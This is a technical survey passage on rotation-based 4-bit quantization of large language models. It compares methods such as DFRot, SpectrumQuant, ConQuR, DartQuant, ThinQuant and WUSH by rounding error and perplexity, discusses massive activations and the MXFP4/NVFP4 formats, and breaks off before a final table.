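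As in SpinQuant's tests, the difference appears only when the activations are rounded coarsely. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, both rotations gave a perplexity of 6.52 on Llama 3 8B and 5.61 on Llama 2 7B. *ApexQuant* (2026) likewise found almost no difference between the two kinds of rotation when rounding weights and cautioned that activations may behave differently.

### Massive activations

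Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value in the residual stream as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size. In a short text, at most four of about 40,000 values at a middle layer of Llama 2 7B meet this definition. They lie in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first period or line break. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive activations. The two average about −1,278 and −788, while the median size is 0.4. In both models, the coordinates with massive activations differ from the outlier dimensions.

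Massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the two massive activations in Llama 2 13B had standard deviations of only 15 and 8. Replacing them with their averages left perplexity at 4.88, but setting them to zero raised it to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses massive activations as constants, much like biases.

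*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise. One or two early blocks write them into the stream, the middle blocks barely change them, and a few late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first in the text. Normalization then turns all such tokens into nearly the same vector, with a few large entries and the rest close to zero. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to these tokens regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. A rounding error on one of them can therefore affect many later tokens, which is probably why a few tokens explain much of the difference between rotations.

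A model does not need massive activations to predict text well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that normalizing each block's output as well as its input reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. But if the extra normalization has unequal gains, it breaks computational invariance, which would make the model harder to rotate.

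### Keeping these tokens at 16 bits

Xiang and Zhang first compared rounding errors token by token at the input to an MLP. Without rotation, ordinary tokens had large errors, and the Hadamard and random orthogonal rotations both greatly reduced them. Tokens with massive activations already had small errors without rotation. The Hadamard rotation reduced them only slightly, and the random orthogonal rotation increased them severalfold.

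To test whether these tokens caused the difference in perplexity, Xiang and Zhang kept their activations at 16 bits and rounded those of all other tokens to 4. This often exempts fewer than one token in a thousand. The table shows WikiText-2 perplexity in W4A4KV4, with weights quantized by GPTQ.

| Model | 16-bit original | Orthogonal | Hadamard | Orthogonal, massive tokens at 16 bits | Hadamard, massive tokens at 16 bits |
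|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 5.68 | 6.68 | 6.37 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 6.00 | 5.51 | 5.38 | 5.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

The gap closes in all four models. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of rounding errors because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect on the models' predictions.

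Exempting these tokens removes about 62% of the perplexity increase on Llama 3 8B under the random orthogonal rotation, but only 18% under the Hadamard rotation. Most of the loss that remains under the Hadamard rotation therefore comes from other sources.

### Why a Hadamard rotation suits these tokens

The following hypothetical example represents a token with one massive activation as the idealized vector (16, 0, 0, 0) and uses the symmetric 4-bit grid from the background section. The third row uses a rotation that sends the first axis to the unit vector (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1).

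| Rotation | Vector | Step | Stored integers | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (16, 0, 0, 0) | 2.29 | (7, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Hadamard | (8, 8, 8, 8) | 1.14 | (7, 7, 7, 7) | 0 |
| Unequal entries | (14.4, 4.8, 4.8, 1.6) | 2.06 | (7, 2, 2, 1) | 1.15 |

Without rotation, the 16 sets the step, and both it and the zeros round exactly. The Hadamard matrix gives every entry the same size, so all four round exactly. The last rotation produces entries of several different sizes, some of which fall between grid levels. The earlier vector (16, 1, −1, 1) needed a rotation because its three small entries rounded to zero, but here the other three entries are already zero.

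Real tokens with massive activations come close to this ideal. Normalization gives every stream vector in Llama 2 13B a length of √5,120, or about 72. The first token's two massive activations become roughly 61 and 38 in size, while a value of median size shrinks to 0.02, so rounding such small values to zero adds very little error.

A random orthogonal rotation removes this advantage. It sends every vector to a random direction, so the rotated entries look Gaussian whatever the original vector was. Their crest factor is typically 3.5 to 3.9, so symmetric 4-bit rounding produces a squared error of about 2.1 to 2.6% of the vector's squared length. Rotation therefore reduces the error for an ordinary token, whose many moderate values would otherwise round to zero, but increases it for a token that was already easy to round. A Hadamard rotation has much the same effect on ordinary tokens, because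 each new entry is a sum of many terms, but it turns a vector with one large entry into one whose entries all have the same size.

Many models have two massive coordinates instead of one. A Hadamard rotation adds their contributions in half of the new coordinates and subtracts them in the other half, so if we ignore the ordinary coordinates, the rotated entries have only two sizes. The larger size sets the quantization step and so has no rounding error, but the smaller may fall between levels. For the two values in Llama 2 13B, the smaller size is 1.66 steps and rounds to 2. The resulting squared error is about 0.2% of the vector's squared length, roughly a tenth of the error under a random orthogonal rotation.

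Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, derived the general pattern that k massive coordinates produce values of up to 2^(k−1) different sizes, so the rotated vector becomes less regular as k grows. They also found that a Hadamard rotation increased the rounding error at two of the MLP output matrices in Llama 2 7B, where the inputs contain massive values. They explain that the rotation did not lower the largest value enough to make the step sufficiently small.

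### DFRot's weighted loss

DFRot looks for a rotation R of the residual stream that reduces the rounding error of ordinary tokens without neglecting the rare ones. It minimizes

E_ordinary‖xR − Q(xR)‖² + γ²·E_massive‖xR − Q(xR)‖²,

where x is a token's normalized stream vector, Q rounds it to 4 bits, and the averages run over tokens without and with massive activations. The weight γ² makes errors on the second group count for more. In practice, the method multiplies those vectors by γ, which multiplies their squared rounding error by γ² because the step grows with the vector.

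The best results came with γ between 50 and 200, or weights of 2,500 to 40,000. A good rotation has to keep errors low on both ordinary tokens and the rare tokens with massive activations. With γ = 1, the optimizer could reduce errors on ordinary tokens while increasing them on the rare ones, and perplexity on Llama 2 13B got worse. Optimizing only for the rare tokens raised errors on ordinary tokens and worsened results on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B.

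DFRot starts from a random Hadamard matrix and alternates between two steps for 100 rounds:

1. Keep R fixed, choose the step and offset of each token's grid, and round the rotated vectors.
2. Keep the rounded vectors fixed as targets, and find the rotation that brings the original vectors closest to them.

The second step is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, the same kind that ProcrustesGPT solves. Let the rows of X be the token vectors and the rows of N their targets. A rotation does not change the length of X, so minimizing ‖XR − N‖² is the same as maximizing tr(RᵀXᵀN). If XᵀN has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, this trace equals tr(Σ·VᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when this matrix is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

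One round would improve the third rotation in the example, which produced (14.4, 4.8, 4.8, 1.6). That vector rounds to a multiple of (7, 2, 2, 1). With only this token to fit, the Procrustes step adjusts the rotation so that the vector points exactly along (7, 2, 2, 1). The vector becomes (14.7, 4.2, 4.2, 2.1), which rounds without error. With thousands of tokens, one rotation cannot match every target, so the method finds a compromise among them.

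If both steps find their optimum, the loss never rises, but the method can get stuck in a local minimum, so the starting point matters. DFRot improved random orthogonal matrices more than Hadamard matrices, but the Hadamard starts still gave better final results. SpinQuant, by contrast, reached nearly the same accuracy from either start on Llama 2 7B.

DFRot needs no gradients through the model. It uses the inputs to every attention and MLP block from a single text of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 131,000 vectors for Llama 2 7B. On one A100 chip, the search takes 8 minutes for the 7B and 8B models and less than 90 minutes for the 70B models.

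### Results on Llama 3 70B and other models

The next table gives WikiText-2 perplexity in W4A4KV4. Xiang and Zhang took the SpinQuant and OSTQuant figures from the OSTQuant paper. OSTQuant learns scaling factors as well as rotations.

| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot | DFRot | SpinQuant | OSTQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 5.96 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 5.49 | 5.43 | 5.74 | 5.25 |
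| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 3.92 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 8.28 | 7.91 | 7.35 | 7.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.86 | 6.02 | 5.03 | 6.24 | 4.01 |

DFRot helps most on Llama 3 70B, where it removes about a third of the perplexity increase. With a 16-bit cache, perplexity falls from 5.92 to 4.97. In W4A4KV4, average accuracy on nine tasks rises from 68.3% to 69.6%, compared with 73.8% for the original model. On the Llama 2 models, the effect is small, and the 70B version gets slightly worse.

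DFRot's lead over SpinQuant on Llama 3 70B may not be real. The comparison uses a SpinQuant figure of 6.24, which is worse than QuaRot's. But Makni and colleagues measured 5.05 for SpinQuant on the same model at the same bit widths, about the same as DFRot's 5.03.

Gains in perplexity did not match gains on other tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, DFRot with a 16-bit cache raised Llama 3 8B from 51.4% to 51.7%, still far below the original model's 62.2%. Llama 2 7B gained more, from 34.8% to 35.5%, although its perplexity had hardly changed. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found perplexity more reliable for ranking activation quantizers. Perplexity and accuracy on factual questions gave the same order for 33 of 34 pairs of settings, but the comparison did not include random orthogonal rotations.

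### A contrast from image networks

Hadamard matrices do not seem to keep their advantage in every kind of network. In *Any Orthogonal Transform Will Do*, Zeinali, Wang and colleagues (2026) quantized a small transformer for super-resolution, which means reconstructing a detailed image from a coarse one. They compared a Hadamard matrix, a random orthogonal matrix and the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a rotation common in image compression. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better) for 4-bit models that enlarge images fourfold.

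| Transform | Result (dB) |
|---|---|
| None, 32-bit original | 32.45 |
| None | 31.74 |
| Random orthogonal | 31.91 |
| DCT | 31.92 |
| Hadamard | 31.98 |

Any rotation was better than none, and the choice among them hardly mattered. The Hadamard version had a small unfair advantage because its vectors had to be padded with zeros to a power of two, which added 0.267 bits per parameter. Zeinali and colleagues estimate that these extra bits are worth about 0.15 dB, which is more than the Hadamard version's lead. Each figure comes from a single run on one set of images, so the results are not enough to rank the three transforms.

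Every transform they tried also narrowed the range of the weights and activations, and they consider this the main reason rotation helps. The benefit came from rotating the activations. In 2-bit models that doubled the image size, rotating only the activations improved the result by 0.36 dB, while rotating only the weights made it 0.22 dB worse.

These results fit DFRot's explanation if the network has no tokens with massive activations, since the two kinds of rotation should then perform equally well. But Zeinali and colleagues did not check for such tokens. Their quantizer also uses one range for a whole matrix of activations instead of one per token, which changes how a single unusual token affects rounding. A cleaner test would compare the two rotations in language models trained with and without massive activations.

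### What DFRot leaves open about learned rotations

The 16-bit test explains why Hadamard rotations beat random orthogonal ones in the four models tested, but not the whole benefit of learning a rotation. Keeping the massive tokens at 16 bits lowered the perplexity of Llama 3 8B under a Hadamard rotation from 8.20 to 7.82. SpinQuant reached 7.35 with those tokens at 4 bits. If the figures are comparable, better rounding of these tokens can account for less than half of SpinQuant's gain on Llama 3 8B and about a third on Llama 2 7B. The rest must come from ordinary tokens, from the weights or from adaptation to the calibration text.

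Massive activations probably also don't explain the differences that Liu and colleagues found among random Hadamard rotations of Llama 2 7B. That model has two massive coordinates, and flipping their signs only changes which new coordinates receive the larger size. The number of entries of each size stays almost the same, and so does the rounding error. Sign flips matter more for the outlier dimensions, which are more numerous. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* reports that trying ten random sign patterns and keeping the best lowered perplexity on Llama 3 8B from 7.45 to 7.40. Adding random signs to the online rotations as well, and rescaling the inputs to the MLP's output matrix, lowered it to 7.20 without gradient-based learning. SpinQuant reached 7.33 under the same weight rounding.

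The example suggests that a better rotation might move tokens toward the corners of a hypercube, which is where the vector (8, 8, 8, 8) points. Some later methods are designed to do this for all tokens, not only those with massive activations.

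## What makes a rotation good: objectives proposed since 2025

SpinQuant optimizes its rotations against the loss of the whole quantized model, so every optimization step runs that model forward and backward. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead optimize a property of the rotated activations that makes them easy to round. They compute this property from a sample of activations, without gradients through the model, so calibration takes much less compute. The methods differ in which property they optimize. Like SpinQuant, they fit only the rotations that they can merge into the weights (R₁ for the residual stream and R₂ for the values) and use fixed Hadamard matrices for the online rotations.

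### How flat a random rotation makes a vector

A uniformly random rotation makes the entries of any vector look Gaussian (see the DFRot section). Ben Basat, Mitzenmacher and Vargaftik (2026) point out in *TORQUE* that the expected rounding error is therefore the same for every input of a given length. This protects against inputs that would otherwise round badly, but it also means no input can be expected to round better than Gaussian numbers do.

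Gaussian numbers are not ideal for rounding with a shared step. The largest of d Gaussian entries is about √(2·log d) times the typical size, or 4.1 for d = 4,096. This ratio, the crest factor, is usually slightly lower for rotated activations. If the crest factor is c and the 4-bit step is one seventh of the largest entry, the squared error is about c²/588 of the vector's squared length, or 2.3% for a typical c of 3.7. Lowering c to 3 would reduce the error to 1.5%, and a vector whose entries all have the same size (c = 1) rounds without error. A rotation fitted to the activations can therefore do better than a random one if it brings the entries closer to equal size.

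One rotation cannot flatten every token completely. Vectors with entries of equal size point to the corners of a hypercube, and in d dimensions, two corners that differ in k signs have a cosine of 1 − 2k/d. Since a rotation preserves the angles between tokens, it can point several of them to corners only if their cosines already have these values. With thousands of tokens, any rotation is a compromise, and the one a method produces depends on how it measures flatness.

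### Equal variance

Haldar, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *SpectrumQuant*, ask only that all coordinates have the same variance over the calibration tokens. If v_i(R) is the variance of coordinate i after the rotation R, they minimize

Σ_i v_i(R)².

A rotation preserves the sum of the variances, so the minimum occurs when they are all equal. The solution needs no iterations:

R = UH,

where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix and H is a Hadamard matrix. U is essentially SliceGPT's rotation, which concentrates the variance in a few coordinates, and H then spreads it evenly. Every entry of H has the square 1/d, so each coordinate's variance is the average of the eigenvalues.

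A Hadamard matrix alone does not guarantee equal variances. In the two-input example from the QuIP section, both variances in the matrix [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] are already 1. The 2×2 Hadamard matrix changes them to 1.9 and 0.1, whereas UH leaves both at 1.

Haldar and colleagues prove that equal variance minimizes the rounding error if the shared step is proportional to the standard deviation of the most variable coordinate. But activation quantizers usually set the step from each token's largest entry, and the variances do not determine that entry. Equal variance is also a weak criterion, because it imposes only d − 1 conditions on a rotation with d(d − 1)/2 free parameters (4,095 conditions on 8.4 million parameters for d = 4,096). Gaussian coordinates of equal variance meet all of these conditions and still have a crest factor of about 3.7.

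Accordingly, Haldar and colleagues found that UH reduced the rounding error in Llama 2 7B by only about 2% on average compared with a Hadamard rotation. In W4A4KV4, the model's average WikiText-2 perplexity over five seeds was 6.28 with UH, 6.21 with QuaRot, and 6.49 with SpinQuant. UH did clearly better on Llama 3 8B, with a perplexity of 7.66, compared with 8.29 for QuaRot and 8.12 for SpinQuant. The 2% figure comes from Llama 2, so it does not explain this larger gain. Calibrating Llama 2 70B took 2.25 GPU-hours with UH and 46.4 with SpinQuant.

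Wang and colleagues tested the variance criterion on their pairwise rotations of queries and keys, for which they could derive an exact optimum. They chose one angle per pair to minimize the larger of the pair's two variances. At the optimum, both variances equal their average, and the implementation came within a millionth of this minimum. Yet perplexity on Llama 3.2 3B was 10.65, worse than with simpler angles that ignored the tokens' positions (10.60) or with no rotation of queries and keys (10.58).

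One reason is that the quantizer sets the step for a key from the range of that token's values, whereas the variance is an average over many tokens and positions. Another is that a rotation within pairs can spread a peak over only two coordinates. As Wang and colleagues increased the size of the mixed blocks from 2 coordinates to all 128, the keys' range, their rounding error and the loss in perplexity all decreased. Applying the variance-optimal rotation before the full Hadamard rotation gave 10.13, no better than the 10.11 from Hadamard alone. This result does not refute SpectrumQuant, which mixes all coordinates, but it shows that equal variance is not enough for a low rounding error.

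### Entries of equal size

Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri (2026), in *ConQuR*, aim directly at the corners of the hypercube. For each token they scale the activation vector to length 1, giving x̃, and minimize

Σ ‖x̃R − z‖², where z = sign(x̃R)/√d.

The target z is the corner nearest to the rotated vector. Expanding the square turns each term into 2 − (2/√d)·‖x̃R‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Minimizing the distance to the corners is therefore the same as maximizing this sum. A term is almost 2 for a vector with one nonzero entry, about 0.40 for Gaussian entries and 0 at a corner. Minimizing the largest entry has the same ideal solution for a single token, but its gradient involves only one coordinate at a time.

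Like DFRot, ConQuR alternates between choosing targets for the current rotation and solving an orthogonal Procrustes problem to bring the vectors as close to those targets as possible. But it uses the nearest corners as targets instead of the rounded vectors, and it weights all tokens equally.

The method updates the rotations after every one or two calibration sequences, so it does not need to store activations on disk. It can also round the activations during calibration, so later layers receive the rounding errors of earlier ones. On Llama 3 8B in W4A4KV4, this rounding lowered average perplexity on three datasets from 10.88 to 10.81. Calibrating Llama 2 7B took 25 minutes on one RTX A6000.

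DartQuant, from Shao and colleagues, works on the small entries instead. For a rotated activation vector with entries x_j, it minimizes what they call the Whip loss,

Σ_j exp(−|x_j|).

The loss is steepest near zero, so it mainly pushes small entries away from zero. Rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so the large entries have to shrink. The unrotated activations resemble a Laplace distribution, and Shao and colleagues derived the loss from the transformation that turns that distribution into a uniform one.

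They also tried more obvious objectives. The variance of a token's entries hardly changes under rotation, because rotation preserves the vector's length and the mean is close to zero. Kurtosis improved only slowly, since a Hadamard rotation has already brought it close to the Gaussian value. Even minimizing the rounding error directly barely reduced it.

DartQuant keeps the rotation R orthogonal by optimizing an unconstrained matrix Z, which any standard optimizer can update, and setting R to the orthogonal factor of Z's QR decomposition. Each step was about 1.4 times as fast as SpinQuant's Cayley update, and 6 steps reached the loss that took the Cayley method 100. For a 70B model, Shao and colleagues measured 0.91 GPU-hours and 23 GiB of memory for DartQuant, compared with 42.9 GPU-hours and 239 GiB for SpinQuant. On Llama 3 70B in W4A4KV4, DartQuant's average accuracy on nine tasks was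 69.1%, compared with 61.5% for QuaRot, 64.8% for SpinQuant and 72.7% for the original model.

The objective does not use the model's predictions, so the rotation is less likely to overfit the calibration text. When Shao and colleagues calibrated Llama 2 7B on WikiText-2, PTB or C4, perplexity on PTB stayed between 42.6 and 43.0. With rotations tuned on the model's loss, it ranged from 38.2 to 45.1.

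These measures of flatness can disagree about which rotation is better. The next table applies them to the two rotated vectors that random signs could produce in the earlier example. The Whip loss is computed with each vector scaled to a root mean square of 1. ThinQuant, discussed next, is based on the fourth powers.

| Measure | (16, 1, −1, 1) | (8.5, 6.5, 8.5, 8.5) | (9.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
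| Squared error at 4 bits | 3 | 0.18 | 1.24 |
| Largest entry | 16 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Sum of absolute values (higher is better) | 19 | 32 | 32 |
| Whip loss | 2.786 | 1.489 | 1.488 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 65,539 | 17,445 | 17,637 |

Both rotations greatly improve every measure. But ConQuR's sum is the same for both rotated vectors, and the Whip loss is slightly lower for the one with the larger error. Only the largest entry and the fourth powers rank the two vectors correctly by error. But a single vector with four entries exaggerates such conflicts, and the measures should agree more often over thousands of tokens.

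### A few tokens determine the maximum

ThinQuant, from Makni and colleagues, starts from the largest entry over all calibration tokens:

minimize over R: max_i ‖x_iR‖_∞,

where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in a vector. Each entry of x_iR is the projection of a token's vector onto one column of R. The largest projection in any direction always belongs to a vector on the outer boundary of the set formed by all the vectors and their negatives. Vectors in the interior can never determine the maximum, whatever the rotation, so the method can ignore them.

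Finding the whole boundary would take too long, so ThinQuant draws 8,192 random directions, records which token has the largest projection onto each, and keeps the tokens that come first most often. In Llama 3 8B, a single token came first in 88% of the directions, probably because it had massive activations. Makni and colleagues also prove that, for a random rotation, leaving out the other tokens changes the maximum by at most L·√(3q) on average, where L is the length of the longest vector and q is the probability that an omitted token comes first in a random direction.

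For the stream rotation of Llama 3 70B, ThinQuant keeps only 161 vectors. They span at most 161 of the stream's 8,192 dimensions, and the objective does not depend on how R acts on the others. The method therefore optimizes an 8,192×161 matrix with orthonormal columns instead of a full rotation, with no further approximation. It fills in the remaining dimensions with a random Hadamard rotation, so the final rotation is fitted on only about 2% of the dimensions.

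The maximum is hard to optimize, so ThinQuant replaces it with the sum of the fourth powers of all entries, which large entries dominate. Before taking fourth powers, it subtracts each rotated vector's mean, because an asymmetric grid can absorb a shift shared by all entries. It optimizes this objective with ADMM, a standard algorithm that alternates between simple updates, one of which is again a Procrustes problem. Fourth powers are closely related to kurtosis, which had worked poorly for Shao and colleagues. ThinQuant's different outcome may be due to the solver or the choice of tokens.

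On Llama 3 70B in W4A4KV4, ThinQuant reached a perplexity of 5.63 after less than 12 minutes of calibration, including 82 seconds of optimization. Its stored activations took up 0.51 GiB instead of 960 GiB. DartQuant took 111 minutes to reach 7.55. SpinQuant reached a lower perplexity than both, 5.05, but took 16.7 GPU-hours. ThinQuant also calibrated Llama 3.1 405B on a single H200 in 2 hours and 7 minutes.

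With so few tokens, the choice of which to use matters a lot. When Makni and colleagues kept the same number of tokens but picked them at random, perplexity on Llama 3 70B was 29.51. Picking the tokens with the largest entries gave 7.00 in the original coordinates and 6.94 after a Hadamard rotation. All three are worse than the 6.04 of the fixed Hadamard rotation, so fitting a rotation to the wrong tokens can be worse than not fitting one at all.

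### Do fitted rotations beat the Gaussian limit?

Thrash and colleagues tested whether fitted rotations make activations flatter than Gaussian numbers. For each token they computed the participation ratio divided by d,

‖y‖₂⁴ / (d·‖y‖₄⁴),

where ‖y‖₄⁴ is the sum of the fourth powers. It is 1/d for a vector with one nonzero entry and 1 when all entries have the same size. If the entries have mean zero, it is also the reciprocal of the kurtosis, so Gaussian entries give 1/3. In Llama 2 7B, the ratio was close to zero without rotation and about 0.3 for most tokens after a Hadamard rotation, much as the Gaussian argument predicts. ConQuR's rotation shifted the whole distribution upward, and some tokens exceeded 0.6, which corresponds to a kurtosis below 1.7. These tokens came from the calibration text, so the improvement on new text may be somewhat smaller.

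The rounding errors follow the same pattern. ConQuR had the lowest relative error in every layer of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B. DartQuant came next, ahead of SpinQuant, DFRot and the fixed Hadamard rotation. Fitted rotations can therefore do better than a random rotation, although most tokens remain far from the corners.

But lower rounding error does not always mean better predictions. The next table lists WikiText-2 perplexities in W4A4KV4 from the papers that introduced ConQuR, ThinQuant and SpectrumQuant. Each row comes from one paper, including its reruns of the older methods. All three papers used GPTQ for the weights.

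| Model (16-bit perplexity) | New method | Fixed Hadamard | SpinQuant | DartQuant | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (5.47) | ConQuR | 6.11 | 6.09 | 6.02 | 6.00 |
| | ThinQuant | – | 6.12 | 6.33 | 6.18 |
| | SpectrumQuant | 6.21 | 6.49 | 6.10 | 6.28 |
| Llama 3 8B (6.14) | ConQuR | 7.78 | 7.75 | 7.54 | 7.44 |
| | ThinQuant | – | 7.67 | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| | SpectrumQuant | 8.29 | 8.12 | 7.52 | 7.66 |
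| Llama 3 70B (2.86) | ConQuR | 8.25 | 5.49 | 5.13 | 5.18 |
| | ThinQuant | 6.04 | 5.05 | 7.55 | 5.63 |

The best fitted rotation beats the fixed Hadamard rotation in every row that includes both. It lowers perplexity by 0.11 on Llama 2 7B, 0.34 to 0.77 on Llama 3 8B, and 1.0 to 3.1 on Llama 3 70B. The ranking of the fitted rotations is much less certain. On Llama 3 8B, DartQuant's perplexity ranges from 7.52 to 8.22 across the three papers, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst methods in the ConQuR row. SpinQuant loses to DartQuant in two of the papers but beats it in the tests by Makni and colleagues. There it also beats ThinQuant on all three models, possibly because its end-to-end loss accounts for which errors affect the output.

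DartQuant's perplexity of 7.55 on Llama 3 70B is probably unrepresentative. Its perplexity averaged 8.13 over three datasets in the original paper and 8.46 in the rerun by Thrash and colleagues. The run by Makni and colleagues also gave 15.69 on C4, so that run's average would be at least 10.6 even if PTB perplexity had not risen. ThinQuant's accuracy advantage over DartQuant depends on this comparison, though its savings in time and storage do not. On the two Llama 2 models not shown in the table, the two methods' perplexities differ by at most 0.04.

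### When the best transform is not a rotation

A rotation preserves the length of every vector, and this constraint can be a disadvantage. In *WUSH*, Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues (2026) drop the constraint and look for the best invertible matrix T to apply to the activations, with its inverse applied to the weights. They divide each vector into groups whose entries share a quantization step, and give each group its own T. From here on, d is the group size, such as 32.

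What makes a rotation good depends on how the rounding error behaves. In the integer model, the error in every entry is proportional to the largest entry in the group, while in the floating-point model, it is proportional to the entry itself.

The comparison is simplest when the weights are equally large in all directions. Let s₁, …, s_d be the root-mean-square sizes of the activations along their principal directions. Under the floating-point model, the output error is proportional to

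- Σ s_k² with no transform or with any rotation
- (Σ s_k)²/d with the best transform.

Rotations therefore bring no benefit under this model. Under the integer model, a Hadamard rotation helps by lowering the largest entry, but it is suboptimal unless all the s_k are equal. For Gaussian or Laplace data, its error is larger than WUSH's by roughly the same factor, the ratio of Σ s_k² to (Σ s_k)²/d, which approaches d if one direction dominates.

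For example, suppose that a group has two uncorrelated inputs with root-mean-square sizes of 9 and 1, and that the weights for both have size 1. The two expressions are 82 and 50. The best transform first divides the larger input by 3 and multiplies its weights by 3, so that the activations and the weights both have sizes 3 and 1. This is SmoothQuant's rule at α = 0.5, with root-mean-square sizes in place of maxima. A Hadamard matrix then mixes the two coordinates. If the inputs are correlated, WUSH rescales along suitable combinations of coordinates instead. In general, its formula is

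T = H·S^(−½)·Uᵀ·W′ᵀ.

Here the activations are column vectors, W′W′ᵀ and X′X′ᵀ are the matrices of average products for the weights and the activations, and USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of W′ᵀX′. After the transform, both matrices of average products become HSHᵀ, whose diagonal entries are all equal. WUSH thus also equalizes the coordinates, but it first balances the activations against the weights.

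The table shows the output error, in thousandths, that Chen and colleagues measured in one block of Qwen3-8B with 4-bit integers in groups of 32.

| Transform | Query | Attention output | MLP gate | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 4.55 | 55.9 | 19.3 |
| Random rotation | 5.79 | 2.94 | 4.22 | 3.10 |
| Hadamard | 5.57 | 2.86 | 4.09 | 3.03 |
| WUSH without its Hadamard matrix | 213 | 4.54 | 50.2 | 13.1 |
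| WUSH | 2.39 | 2.10 | 3.43 | 2.55 |

WUSH's error is 57% lower than the Hadamard rotation's for the query matrix, but only 16% lower for the gate and output matrices of the MLP. Most of the benefit disappears without the final Hadamard matrix. The accuracy gain also shrinks with better rounding. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in a 4-bit floating-point format, WUSH scored 2.8 points higher than the best Hadamard-based method when both used round-to-nearest, but only 0.7 points higher when both used GPTQ.

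### Which non-orthogonal maps can be merged

The half of WUSH that acts on the weights adds no computation at run time, but the half that acts on the activations has to run online because a dense non-orthogonal matrix cannot pass through RMSNorm. Chen and colleagues combined the transform and the rounding in one program. With the 4-bit multiplication included, throughput differed by an average of 1.3% from that of the same steps with an online Hadamard transform. On an RTX 5090, individual layers ran up to 5.8 times as fast as at 16 bits, compared with up to 6.6 times for the 4-bit multiplication alone.

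Dense non-orthogonal transforms cannot be combined with the preceding normalization layer, but simple scaling can. The attention and MLP blocks allow further exceptions to this restriction, which Haldar and colleagues state for non-orthogonal transforms in general.

| Place | Non-orthogonal map that can be merged | How it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized input of a block | scaling of each coordinate | the gains multiply and the readers divide |
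| Values, within each head | any invertible matrix | the output matrix applies the inverse |
| Queries and keys | scaling of each pair that position encoding turns | the queries multiply and the keys divide |
| Hidden vector of a gated MLP | scaling of each neuron | the input matrix without the nonlinearity multiplies and the output matrix divides |

The scaling in the first row also works after a rotation. Folding has set the gains to 1, so a method can choose new gains in the rotated coordinates and divide the readers' corresponding rows by them. The map for attention values can be dense, as in QuaRot's value rotation, because attention weights mix only across tokens.

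OSTQuant learns scaling factors together with rotations, using an end-to-end loss. Shao and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 70B in W4A4KV4, where its perplexity averaged 7.76 over three datasets, compared with 8.13 for DartQuant and 10.17 for SpinQuant. But DartQuant scored higher on the nine accuracy tasks, at 69.1% to OSTQuant's 67.8%.

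## Where rotation helps less or does harm

Most of the methods so far round to an integer grid, with one step size for each token's whole activation vector. Newer chips use formats in which every 16 or 32 values share a scale, and with these formats, rotating the whole vector can do more harm than good. A rotation can also look better than it is, because researchers mostly choose and compare rotations by perplexity, which doesn't always reflect damage to particular abilities.

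### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply numbers in two such formats: MXFP4, an open industry standard, and Nvidia's own NVFP4. Both store each value as a sign and one of eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The sizes are closer together near zero, where most values are. The formats differ in their blocks and scales, as Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025).

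| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale of each block | a power of two | an 8-bit floating-point number |
| Average bits per value, with scales | 4.25 | 4.5 |

MXFP4's power-of-two scale is coarse. For a block with largest value M, the standard sets it to 2^(⌊log₂M⌋ − 2), so M divided by the scale lies between 4 and 8. If the result is just above 4, the block doesn't use the level 6. If it is well above 6, the format clips it. NVFP4's finer scale can bring M close to 6 in every block.

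Rotation helps less when each small block of 16 or 32 values has its own scale, because an outlier then coarsens the rounding only within its block. It also helps less on a floating-point grid, whose levels are unevenly spaced. Jokar rounded 12,288 groups of 128 activations from TinyLlama to 4 bits, with an unrestricted scale for each group. A Hadamard rotation improved the ratio of signal to rounding noise by 6.2 decibels on the integer grid but only 2.8 on the floating-point grid, where the ratio was already 3.5 decibels higher before rotation.

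### How one outlier reaches every block

Suppose a vector has 16 entries in four blocks of four. The first block is (16, 1, −1, 1), as before, and the other three are each (1, 1, −1, 1). A block-confined rotation applies the 4×4 Hadamard matrix to each block, whereas a whole-vector rotation applies the 16×16 Hadamard matrix to all 16 entries. The next table shows the largest entry in each block and the total squared error after rounding to the grid above.

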